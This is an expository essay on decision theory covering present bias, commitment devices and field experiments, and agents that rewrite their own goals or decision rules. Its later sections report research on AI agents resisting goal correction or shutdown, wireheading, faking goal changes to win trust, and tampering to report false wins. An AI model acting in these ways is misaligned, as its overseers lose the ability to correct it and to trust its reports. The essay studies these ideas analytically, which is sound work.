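Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known reward x, which varies from round to round, or bet on a distant binary digit of π and receive that digit as its reward. The hypothesis "take x and get x" is always accurate, so from some point on the agent can never estimate its reward at less than x. The hypothesis "bet on the digit and get 0.49" underestimates the average reward, because the digit is 1 about half the time, so the agent's estimate can't stay below 0.49 either. The same holds for every value below ½. In the long run, the agent must therefore estimate at least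 ½ or x, whichever is larger, and it must earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by betting when x is below ½ and taking x when x is above ½, with ever rarer exceptions.

The standard also covers a case in which a perfectly informed maximizer can't exist. One option gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would take the first option would know that the second was worth 1, and would take that instead. But if it knew it would take the second, it would know that the second was worth 0, and would take the first. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this contradiction because their agent learns only from the rewards it receives. The hypothesis "take the first option and get ½" is always accurate, so the agent comes to take the first option almost every time.

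A limited agent can choose which hypothesis to follow by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts, up to the balance in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, subtracts the bid from that account and adds the reward it actually receives. Every account also gets a small allowance, so that the agent never stops testing a hypothesis just because it had a bad start. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

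If one option in each round guarantees a given reward, and a fast program can identify that option, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit, but it may accept any number of them first. The agent also considers only the reward from the present decision, so the standard doesn't cover an agent that must plan through a decision tree. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some version of their standard would also make an agent's beliefs coherent in the way logical induction does.

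They argue that there can be no general theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. A bounded-optimal program would be the best available from its first decision, but perhaps nobody can find it. Oesterheld and colleagues can fully describe their agent, but they can't say how long it will take to choose well. The trading program with 1,000 decisions left could lose money on all of them without violating their standard, so it still has to estimate how much its flaw will cost.

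## Preferences that change over time and how precommitment holds them in place

An agent can satisfy all four axioms every day and still abandon its own plans. Suppose it can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31. It values each option by the expected number of dollars, except that it multiplies anything it will get later than today by 0.7. On day 0, both payments are in the future. The $100 is worth 70 to it and the $110 is worth 77, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 counts in full while the $110 is still worth only 77, so the agent takes the $100.

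Economists call this pattern present bias. On each of the two days, a single utility function represents the agent's preferences over lotteries, so those preferences satisfy the axioms. But the agent's utility function on day 30 ranks the two payments differently from its function on day 0. The agent with the numbered tickets also abandoned a plan, but it did so because its preferences violated independence. Here the agent faces no chance event, has nothing to learn, and could have predicted the change. Laibson's consumer, who always gave the current day twice the weight of each later day, had the same bias.

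A factor of 0.7 is mild by some estimates. In an experiment described in *Temptation* (2024), people divided a workload between two weeks. When their choice was certain to count, they acted on average as if they gave the future a weight of 0.58. When each choice had only a 10% chance of counting, as is usual in such experiments, the estimated weight was 1.01, which means no present bias. Some apparent present bias may therefore be a preference for certainty, as in the Allais choices.

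### Which discount functions avoid reversals

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when an agent that keeps reconsidering its plan will go on confirming it. On day τ, his agent maximizes a weighted sum of the satisfaction it gets at different dates,

Σ λ(t − τ)·u(cₜ),

where cₜ is what it consumes on day t, u measures the resulting satisfaction, and the weight λ depends only on how far away the day is. (Strotz treats time as continuous, so his sum is an integral.)

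On day 0, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 is λ(31)/λ(30). On day 30, it is λ(1)/λ(0). If these ratios differ, as they do for the present-biased agent (1 and 0.7), some pair of payments will make the agent change its mind. The same reasoning applies to any two neighboring days and any day on which the agent might reconsider, so to avoid this, the weight has to fall by the same proportion with each day of delay. This is called exponential discounting, λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

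Impatience alone doesn't cause reversals. An agent that takes off 10% for each day of delay regards $110 tomorrow as worth $99 today. It therefore prefers $100 on day 30 to $110 on day 31, whether it chooses on day 0, on day 30 or on any day in between. Valuing some dates more than others doesn't cause reversals either. Strotz uses the example of champagne on his birthday, September 26. If he gives that day extra weight because it is his birthday, that weight stays the same as the day approaches.

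The lecture notes *Time Preferences* derive exponential discounting from two main conditions. One of them, stationarity, requires an agent to rank two sequences of payments the same way if both are delayed by a day and preceded by an identical payment. The present-biased agent violates it by preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Like independence, stationarity requires the agent to ignore something the options share, but the four axioms don't imply it.

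Rationality may not require stationarity. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a truly forward-looking agent cares about its well-being on all future days and is therefore necessarily time-inconsistent. Suppose an agent's well-being on any day is that day's satisfaction, plus half of the next day's well-being, plus a tenth of the well-being of the day after that. Tomorrow's satisfaction then has a weight of 0.5. Satisfaction on the day after tomorrow counts both directly and through tomorrow's well-being, so its weight is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, or 70% of tomorrow's. But when tomorrow comes, the next day's satisfaction will have only 50% of the weight of the current day's.

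### What the reversal costs

Suppose the present-biased agent starts with a claim to $100 on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to $110 on day 31, for a fee of $5. The agent accepts, because the swap raises the value of its claim from 70 to 77. On day 30, the trader offers to swap the claims back for $20. The agent accepts again, because it would have $80 today and it values $110 tomorrow at only 77. The trader has gained $25, and the agent is worse off by its preferences on both days. On day 0, it would value this outcome at 0.7 × 80 − 5 = 51, compared with 70 for its original claim, and on day 30 it has $80 instead of $100.

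*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* concludes more generally that a consumer whose tastes change is vulnerable to trades like these. As with Laibson's consumer, competition among traders would limit the loss, and so would foresight.

But foresight doesn't get the agent the $110. The table shows what happens if there is no trader, and the agent may be able to pay $2 on day 0 for a lock that keeps it from taking the $100.

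| Agent | On day 0 | On day 30 | Value seen from day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Expects to wait, so ignores the lock | Takes the $100 | 70 |
| Sophisticated, with no lock for sale | Expects to take the $100 | Takes the $100 | 70 |
| Sophisticated, with a lock for sale | Pays $2 for the lock | Has to wait | 75 |
| Resolute | Plans to wait | Waits as planned | 77 |

Without a lock, the sophisticated agent gets the same as the naive one. Its foresight helps only if it has other decisions to make. For example, the naive agent might put down a deposit on a trip it plans to pay for with the $110 and then lose the deposit, while the sophisticated agent wouldn't book the trip. Strotz calls this approach consistent planning, in which the agent rejects every plan it won't follow and picks the best of the rest. His other strategy is precommitment, which the lock provides. The resolute agent does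 best, if an agent can really choose on day 30 against the preference it has then.

### Ways to bind a later self

The simplest kind of precommitment removes an option. The standard example, which the social theorist Jon Elster made famous, is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Strotz similarly chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

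A penalty leaves the option open but makes it more costly. If the agent in the example must pay $25 to take the $100 early, it keeps only $75 on day 30. That is less than the 77 it gets by waiting, so it waits and never pays. Any penalty above $23 would have the same effect.

An agent can also hand the decision to someone else. Strotz mentions actors and other well-paid professionals who employ firms to manage their money. This works only if the client can't overrule the manager when tempted. For the same reason, Ulysses told his crew to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go.

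Some people bind themselves with only a private rule, such as never drinking before dinner. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, this can work because the person treats today's choice as a sign of how she will choose in all similar cases. Suppose the agent expects to face the choice between $100 and $110 on four later occasions, and believes that it will choose each time as it does today. Taking the $100 is worth 100 + 4 × 70 = 380, while waiting for the $110 is worth 77 + 4 × 77 = 385, so it waits. With only three later occasions, it would take the $100.

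Unlike a resolute agent, this one acts on the preference it has at the time. But the rule is fragile, because by its present preferences the agent would do best to take the $100 today and wait on all the other occasions, for a total of 408. Once it believes that today is an exception, the rule no longer gives it a reason to wait.

### Preferring a smaller menu

In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described an agent that wants fewer options without any conflict between its earlier and later selves. It ranks menus, meaning the sets of options it might later choose from, and it assigns a menu A the value

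max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options in A. The function u measures how good an option is, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent picks the option with the highest sum of the two. The cost of self-control is the difference between the temptation of the most tempting option and that of the one it picks.

Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and cake has a u of 4 and a v of 5.

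| Menu | What the agent eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 |
| Salad and cake | Salad, after resisting the cake | 5 |
| Cake only | Cake | 4 |

If the cake's v were 8, the agent would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 4, the same as cake alone. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would never pay to remove the cake, because it could ignore an option it didn't want.

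Gul and Pesendorfer's agent still satisfies versions of the four axioms, applied to menus of lotteries instead of single lotteries. They add the condition that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu combining the two is no better than A and no worse than B. So a consistent agent can want fewer options because it cares about what it has to resist.

The present-biased agent wants to restrict its future options because it would otherwise make the wrong choice. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent may want to restrict them even if it would choose correctly, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) cites a laboratory experiment in which between 23% and 36% of subjects were of this second type.

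### Locked savings and deposits against smoking

Economists have tested whether people will restrict their own future choices when they get nothing else in return. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of these clients, selected at random, an account that paid ordinary interest but locked the money until the client reached a date or a sum she had chosen. Of those 710, 202 (28%) opened an account.

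After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group chosen for the offer than in the control group. This difference was roughly 80% of the average starting balance. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain was not clearly larger than in a third group that the bank's marketers had only encouraged to save. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit. But people who used the lock seem to have liked it. Clients left their savings in 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date.

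Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open an account, though the link was weak for men. Some people may have wanted to protect their money from their families rather than from their later selves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered an account of their own.

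J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021) reviews 12 randomized evaluations of 21 savings products in Africa and Asia. More than 20% of the people offered each product accepted it, although many didn't use it. Products with looser restrictions were often more popular. In Kenya, 74% of people used a metal savings box if they kept the key, compared with 65% if someone else did.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers deposited money in an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed, and on average they deposited about as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

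Two thirds of the signers failed the test and lost their money. Even so, the offer seems to have helped. In a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake, the pass rate was between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points higher among smokers who had received the offer than in the control group, depending on how Giné and colleagues accounted for people who weren't tested. The contract itself can't explain the whole difference. In the largest wave of the experiment, 24% of the signers who took the surprise test passed, as did 18% of the smokers who had turned the contract down and 14% of the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that just knowing about the contract may have changed some people's behavior.

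### Commitments that are too weak

An agent that misjudges its own bias can be worse off for having committed. Suppose the agent in the example believes that on day 30 it will multiply later payments by 0.8. It therefore expects to value the $110 at $88, so it thinks any penalty above $12 will make it wait, and it sets one of $15. On day 30, its factor is still 0.7, so it takes the $100, pays the penalty and is left with $85. A completely naive agent would have avoided this loss because it would have seen no need for a penalty, and a fully sophisticated agent would have set one large enough to make it wait.

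John developed a model of this mistake and ran an experiment with 913 people in the Philippines. Some were offered an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty if they fell three deposits behind. The 27% who accepted chose their own penalty, above a set minimum. Average savings rose by 429 pesos compared with the control group, while the increase was 148 pesos for an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

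But 55% of the clients who opened the new account defaulted, and most lost about a day's wages. Bad luck doesn't seem to be the main reason, because illness or lost income would have spread the defaults over the whole period, whereas most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Four in five had chosen the minimum penalty. Present-biased clients who seemed more aware of their bias were less likely to open an account, and if they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Failure was also common in earlier experiments that John reviewed. For example, only 20% of people who bet on losing weight won their bets.

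Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they came at least 12 times in four weeks. Of the 1,248 members, 49% chose the condition, but between 27% and 34% also accepted conditions that required them to come *less* often than a given number of times. Members who accepted one kind of condition were more likely to accept the other. Some of them were probably misjudging the value of the contracts, so the 49% is weaker evidence than it seems that many people know they need help.

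Carrera and colleagues estimated that the members multiplied later benefits by 0.55 on average but believed their factor was 0.84. When members learned how much people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer chose to commit. Those who chose the 12-visit condition exercised more, but they were an estimated $18.69 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and lost the $80.

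People can also turn down a commitment that would help them. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,500 borrowers in Mexico City, who normally had three months to repay a loan however they liked. When the lender required monthly payments, with a small fee for paying late, borrowing costs fell by 19% and defaults by 17.5%. When borrowers had a choice, only 11% chose the monthly payments, even though those who declined would have saved at least as much on average. The borrowers put their chance of recovering their valuables at 92%, but 44% of ordinary loans ended in default. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence but could not establish the cause.

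### Binding and new information

Even an agent that knows its own bias loses flexibility when it binds itself. Suppose the agent might have an emergency on day 30 that would double the value of each dollar it has that day. A free lock is worth 77 on day 0, with or without an emergency. Without the lock, the agent takes the $100 on day 30, which is worth 70 on day 0 if there is no emergency and 140 if there is. If the chance of an emergency is above 10%, the agent should refuse the lock.

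A $25 penalty for taking the money early is better than the lock. On an ordinary day 30 the agent waits, but in an emergency it takes the $100 and pays the penalty. The remaining $75 is then worth 150 on day 30, or 105 as seen from day 0. With a 10% chance of an emergency, the penalty gives the agent 79.8 on average, compared with 77 for either the lock or no commitment. The best penalty is the lowest one that still makes the agent wait on an ordinary day, because the agent loses least if it has to pay. An exception for emergencies would be better still, if someone can verify them. The accounts in Ashraf and colleagues' study allowed withdrawals for a medical emergency or a death in the family, and nobody used the exception in the first six months.

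Strotz thought that people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. In a voucher experiment reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), 10% of participants paid to commit themselves in advance, and 14.4% paid to keep the freedom to decide later.

### Whose desires should count

John judges commitments by the preferences people have before the temptation arrives. Many economists do the same, but this convention favors the earlier self over the later one. Strotz doubted that anything could settle the conflict between them. He wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals," and compared them to brothers who share an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over. If the eldest puts the estate in a trust, he imposes his wishes on brothers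 who will have their own.

The best argument for siding with the earlier self is that it is impartial between the two dates. From day 0 through day 29, the agent gives equal weight to days 30 and 31, and it favors day 30 only once that day arrives. Even then, it would choose $110 on day 61 over $100 on day 60, so it has little reason to dismiss the reasoning behind its plan. Strotz suggested, partly on practical grounds, that people can be trusted to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of those dates is close.

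The later self knows more, however, and has to live with the result. The earlier self also stops being impartial when its own day is at stake. On day 0, the present-biased agent will borrow money and leave its later self to repay it. A loan can bind the later self as firmly as a savings plan, and Strotz asked whether a man should be allowed to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. If earlier desires always outranked later ones, the answer would be yes. So the savings plan deserves more respect because the agent was impartial when making it, not because it came first.

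This defense of binding doesn't cover people whose values change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. He is afraid that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he asks her never to do so, even if he begs her. When he begs her years later, he may have grown fond of his wealth, as he feared, or he may have found good reasons to think that his plan would harm the peasants. His preferences before and after could be the same in either case, so his wife would need to know why they changed.

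Another response is to treat the earlier and later selves as different agents, each entitled to its own preferences. On this view, the trader who made $25 dealt with two agents, and neither acted against its own preferences. One objection is that making and carrying out a decision takes time, so a self that lasted only a moment could not be an agent. Even if the selves are separate agents, they have reason to cooperate, because both would have been better off if neither had traded. They could avoid the loss by always keeping the $100 or by always waiting for the $110, so the threat of exploitation doesn't determine which self's preference they should follow.

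## Agents that rewrite their own preferences or decision rules

A lock or a penalty holds a later self to a plan without changing its preferences, but an agent that can edit its own program could change the preferences themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) repeated his prediction that self-improving systems would come to follow the prescriptions of economic theory. He also expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification.

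An agent has only its present goals by which to judge a proposed change to them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to alter to play checkers as well. The robot resists because it would end up playing less chess. It might accept the change if the alternative were being shut down, since it would then play no chess. Similarly, a system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

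The two predictions conflict when an agent's goals are themselves inconsistent. For example, the professor with three contracts prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and he can't remove this cycle without changing at least one of these preferences.

### Three ways to evaluate a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument for goal protection into mathematical form and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, an agent in their model makes a move in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have from the next step on. It can always keep the one it has. It values an action at

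E[u(h) + γ·V(h)],

where h is the history after the action, u(h) is the utility of that step (between 0 and 1), V(h) is the value of everything that follows, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they use for u, and in whose choices they assume when they calculate V.

In their example, a program plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it has 100 games left. It would win 80 of them if it went on wanting to win, and none if it stopped caring. Leaving out discounting, the three kinds of agent value the command like this:

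| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of ignoring the bug | Value of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy, with the same result | 80 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 80 | 80 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 80 | 0 |

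The hedonistic agent uses the bug to give itself a perfect score. It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive and keep that score. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers can build such an agent by accident if they make it maximize its utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning, without considering that it might change its utility function.

The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the command will affect how it plays. It is indifferent, so it may type the command or damage its own circuits without expecting any loss. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

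Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act just as well by the original utility function. In their model every observation has a positive probability, so switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation would lower the expected value of the future. The agent would therefore do better to keep its current policy, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent might still adopt a policy that would act badly, but only in situations that can never arise.

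"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. When both conditions hold, designers don't also have to penalize self-modification, and a penalty could prevent useful changes such as faster code.

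"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal, even if that goal was a mistake. If the designers gave the chess program the wrong utility function, the program will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose designers meant it to learn its values gradually will have an incentive to stop learning, and one that sometimes explores at random may remove the exploration because it lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the game software so that it reports wins that never happened.

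### Fixing discount weights to the calendar

A realistic agent can also use its present preferences to repair an inconsistency. The present-biased agent multiplies the value of everything later than today by 0.7, so on day 30 it would take $100 instead of following its plan to wait until day 31 for $110. On day 0, it can prevent this by attaching its discount weights to calendar dates instead of delays. Day 0 keeps a weight of 1, and every later date permanently gets a weight of 0.7. On day 30, the $100 still counts as 70 and the $110 as 77, so the agent waits. It does as well as the resolute agent without acting against a preference.

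The rewrite also leaves more flexibility than a lock or a penalty. If an emergency doubles the value of money on day 30, the rewritten agent takes the $100, which is now worth 140 to it, over the alternative, which is worth 77, and it pays nothing for changing its plan. With a 10% chance of an emergency, the rewrite is worth 83.3 on day 0, compared with 79.8 for the $25 penalty.

A naive agent would never make the change, because it expects to wait anyway. A sophisticated agent may put it off. If the rewrite takes $5 worth of effort, doing it tomorrow always seems to take only $3.50 worth, so the agent delays it until day 29, its last chance before the temptation arrives.

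The reversals stop once the agent has made the change, but its later choices depend on when it made the change. Suppose that on each of days 0, 30 and 60, the agent chooses between $100 immediately and $110 a day later.

| Day of the rewrite | Choice on day 0 | Choice on day 30 | Choice on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Takes $100 | Waits | Waits |
| Day 30 | Takes $100 | Takes $100 | Waits |
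| Day 60 | Takes $100 | Takes $100 | Takes $100 |

Each rewrite makes a permanent exception for the day it happens. For this agent, the exception stops mattering once that day is over, but with other discount functions it can matter for much longer. Suppose an agent gives a payment d days away a weight of 1/(1 + d). If it fixes its weights on day 0, then on day 99 it will wait a day for any sum that is more than 1% larger. A copy that started with the same preferences but fixes its weights on day 99 will wait that day only if the sum more than doubles. Both are dynamically consistent from day 99 on.

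### Three ways to break a cycle

The professor's present preferences give him less guidance. He can break his cycle by reversing any one of its three links.

| Preference he reverses | New ranking, best first | Contract he takes if offered all three |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |
| C over A | A, B, C | A |

If he compares the repairs by the contract each would lead him to take, he prefers the third repair to the first, the first to the second, and the second to the third, so his preferences among the repairs also form a cycle. If the dean sold him drafts of the three repairs, he could lose money swapping drafts just as he did swapping contracts.

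He might also reason that if each step up in rank is worth more than $500 to him, perhaps two steps should be worth more than $1,000, in which case he ought to reverse his preference for C over A. But that assumes the values of the two steps add up, and his preference for C over A is evidence that for him they don't.

Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, had already studied agents that choose their own beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning much as they choose outward actions. In one of his examples, he packs his car each morning on the assumption that it will start. If packing takes 2 minutes and checking the engine takes 30, the assumption is worth making whenever the car has more than a 1 in 15 chance of working. An agent can therefore have good reason to adopt a belief that goes beyond its evidence, as long as it takes into account the consequences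 of being wrong.

Doyle distinguishes two ways to compare changes to oneself. An agent can rank them by its current preferences, or it can require that the changed agent would rank its own state at least as high as the alternatives. Neither test helps the professor. His current preferences don't rank any of the three repairs first, and each repaired professor would approve of his own repair. The second test is also too easy to pass, since the chess program that sets its utility to 1 would rank its new state as high as any other.

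Doyle also compares an agent with conflicting attitudes to a committee, and borrows the test of Pareto optimality from economics. A resolution passes this test if every alternative would sacrifice some preference that the resolution satisfies. All three repairs pass, because each gives up a different one of the professor's three preferences and keeps the other two. Doyle concludes that there is no single ideal way for an inconsistent agent to behave, just as there is no single accepted form of government. In the short run, the agent can base each action on some consistent part of its preferences, although an observer will then find its actions inconsistent with each other.

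At one point Doyle suggests that a person torn between two desires could become happier by abandoning one of them. That is how a hedonistic agent reasons, because the gain appears only if we count just the desires the person keeps. A realistic agent would also consider how much less the abandoned desire would be satisfied.

Self-modification can therefore make an agent's later choices agree with the desires it has at the time of the change. This is very useful when those desires favor a particular change, as they did when John and David signed the contract that filled the gaps in their joint preferences. But self-modification can't determine which day's desires the present-biased agent should preserve, or which of his three preferences the professor should give up. Doyle ends by asking whose values should guide a self-modifying agent. He answers that it must use the values it has inherited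 or adopted, though it may still ask why it should have these and not others.

### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they optimize perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that sometimes pick a slightly suboptimal action. Suppose an agent's first choice, including its choice of successor, loses at most ε in expected discounted utility. With discount factor γ, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹·δ at step 1, so the agent may install a successor that behaves well at first but loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t.

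For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The most an agent can expect from the future is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Step | Most it can expect to lose from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

If the agent couldn't modify itself and made errors of the same size at every step, its loss would stay at 0.01.

Mistaken knowledge causes larger losses at first, but they don't grow. An agent that optimizes perfectly can lose up to 0.2 if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, and up to about 1.65 if its probabilities are off by up to 0.01. The agent keeps acting on its nearly correct knowledge and never installs a successor that it expects to do worse. Tětek and colleagues found the same for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

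The figures in the table are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. The decay matters only to someone who cares about the later steps more than the agent does. The agent has never lost more than 0.01 by its own discounted standard. But designers often add discounting to make calculation easier, even though they want the system to work just as well in later years, so a system that looks almost perfect by its own standard could become useless to them.

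### Changing goals to win trust

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's self-modifications affect the world only through its outward acts. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, drop this assumption. They argue that an AI may have reason to change its goals if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

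In one of their examples, an AI promises a woman called Alice a reward for cooperating. Suppose her cooperation is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward would lose it 3. Once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and refuses. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking its word would be worse than losing 3, she cooperates and the AI ends up with 7, which its old utility function also ranks above the 0 it gets if she refuses. Omohundro had allowed for this kind of exception, citing an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attacks.

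The same move can help an agent bargain. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has rewritten itself to find any share below $80 unbearable will probably get $80. But if both agents do this, neither gets anything.

Honesty can be a disadvantage too. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if it can't tell which it is. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak. If a raid means a loss of 2 and destruction a loss of 10, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses only 2.

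A series of changes can take an agent much further from its original goal than it would have accepted at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Then they unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI now works against the only thing it originally wanted, even though it approved of each change at the time.

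An agent that changes its goals to gain a partner's trust could make the new goals forbid any later change that would be worse by the old ones. But the partner would then trust it less, because the old goals would still influence it. Those old goals also give the agent a reason to fake the change rather than make it, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues expect the pressure to change goals to be greatest where many equally capable AIs barely survive. The AIs that remain in such conditions might have given up almost everything they first cared about.

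### Acting on the policy one would have chosen

An agent wouldn't need to rewrite its goals to keep a promise if its decision rule already told it to do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to. Wei Dai proposed such a rule in 2009, called updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it considers its policies from the point of view it had before learning anything, finds the one with the highest expected utility, and does what that policy prescribes for its present situation:

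π* = argmax E[u | the agent follows π], over all policies π,

where the expectation uses the agent's original probabilities.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer therefore refuses, but if it knew about the toss in advance, it would pay up to $45 to rewrite itself into an agent that pays on heads. An updateless agent pays without having to rewrite itself.

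This is consistent with Hammond's result that an expected-utility maximizer can always follow the plan that looked best at the start. That result applies to ordinary decision trees, where the payoff on one branch can't depend on what the agent would have done on another, but the predictor's payment depends on exactly that. Like the resolute agent, the updateless agent gives up decision-tree separability, since it pays even though the $100 it might have won on tails is no longer available.

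In Dai's first version of the theory, an agent chooses its response to each situation separately, which can leave it worse off. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the first choice, and tells it each time which choice it is making. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red has an expected payoff of $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. In the second version, which the formula above describes, the agent chooses its whole policy at once and presses green both times.

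### Which properties survive

Demski and colleagues study which properties of an agent "tile", meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer's decision rule doesn't tile if the agent expects a counterfactual mugging. The second version of updateless decision theory does tile in a fair world, where results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. The proof is that for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. In a fair world the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

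This also limits Miller and colleagues' argument. If Alice can read an updateless agent's program and responds only to what it would do, the agent can make its promise credible without changing its goals. But if she trusts only agents that have visibly rewritten themselves, the world is unfair in Demski and colleagues' sense, and the agent may still have to change its goals.

Demski and colleagues find this first theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A real agent keeps working out new things, so it needs grounds for trusting a successor whose actions it can't yet predict. Earlier work required an agent to prove that its successor's actions would be good, but Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid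 this obstacle.

Demski and colleagues prove another theorem for the first version of the theory, in which the agent knows only that its later choices will follow its decision rule. But the theorem allows each self-modification to change only one response and assumes there are no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit the assumption is rather strong.

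### How far back to go

An updateless agent depends heavily on its earliest beliefs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 forum post, argues that this dependence takes the demand for consistency too far. An agent that updates can often recover from mistaken initial beliefs, but an updateless agent may act on them forever. The problem is worse if those beliefs include beliefs about mathematics.

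Suppose the predictor uses distant digits of π instead of a coin, asking for $10 if a digit is even and paying $100 if it is odd. A newly built agent that hasn't done the mathematics might give each digit a 99% chance of being even. By those beliefs, a policy of handing over the $10 is worth $1 − $9.90, a loss of $8.90 per digit on average, so the agent refuses. Later it learns enough mathematics to see that it should have given each digit a 50% chance of being even, which makes the policy worth $45 per digit on average. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, it will keep refusing with every new digit.

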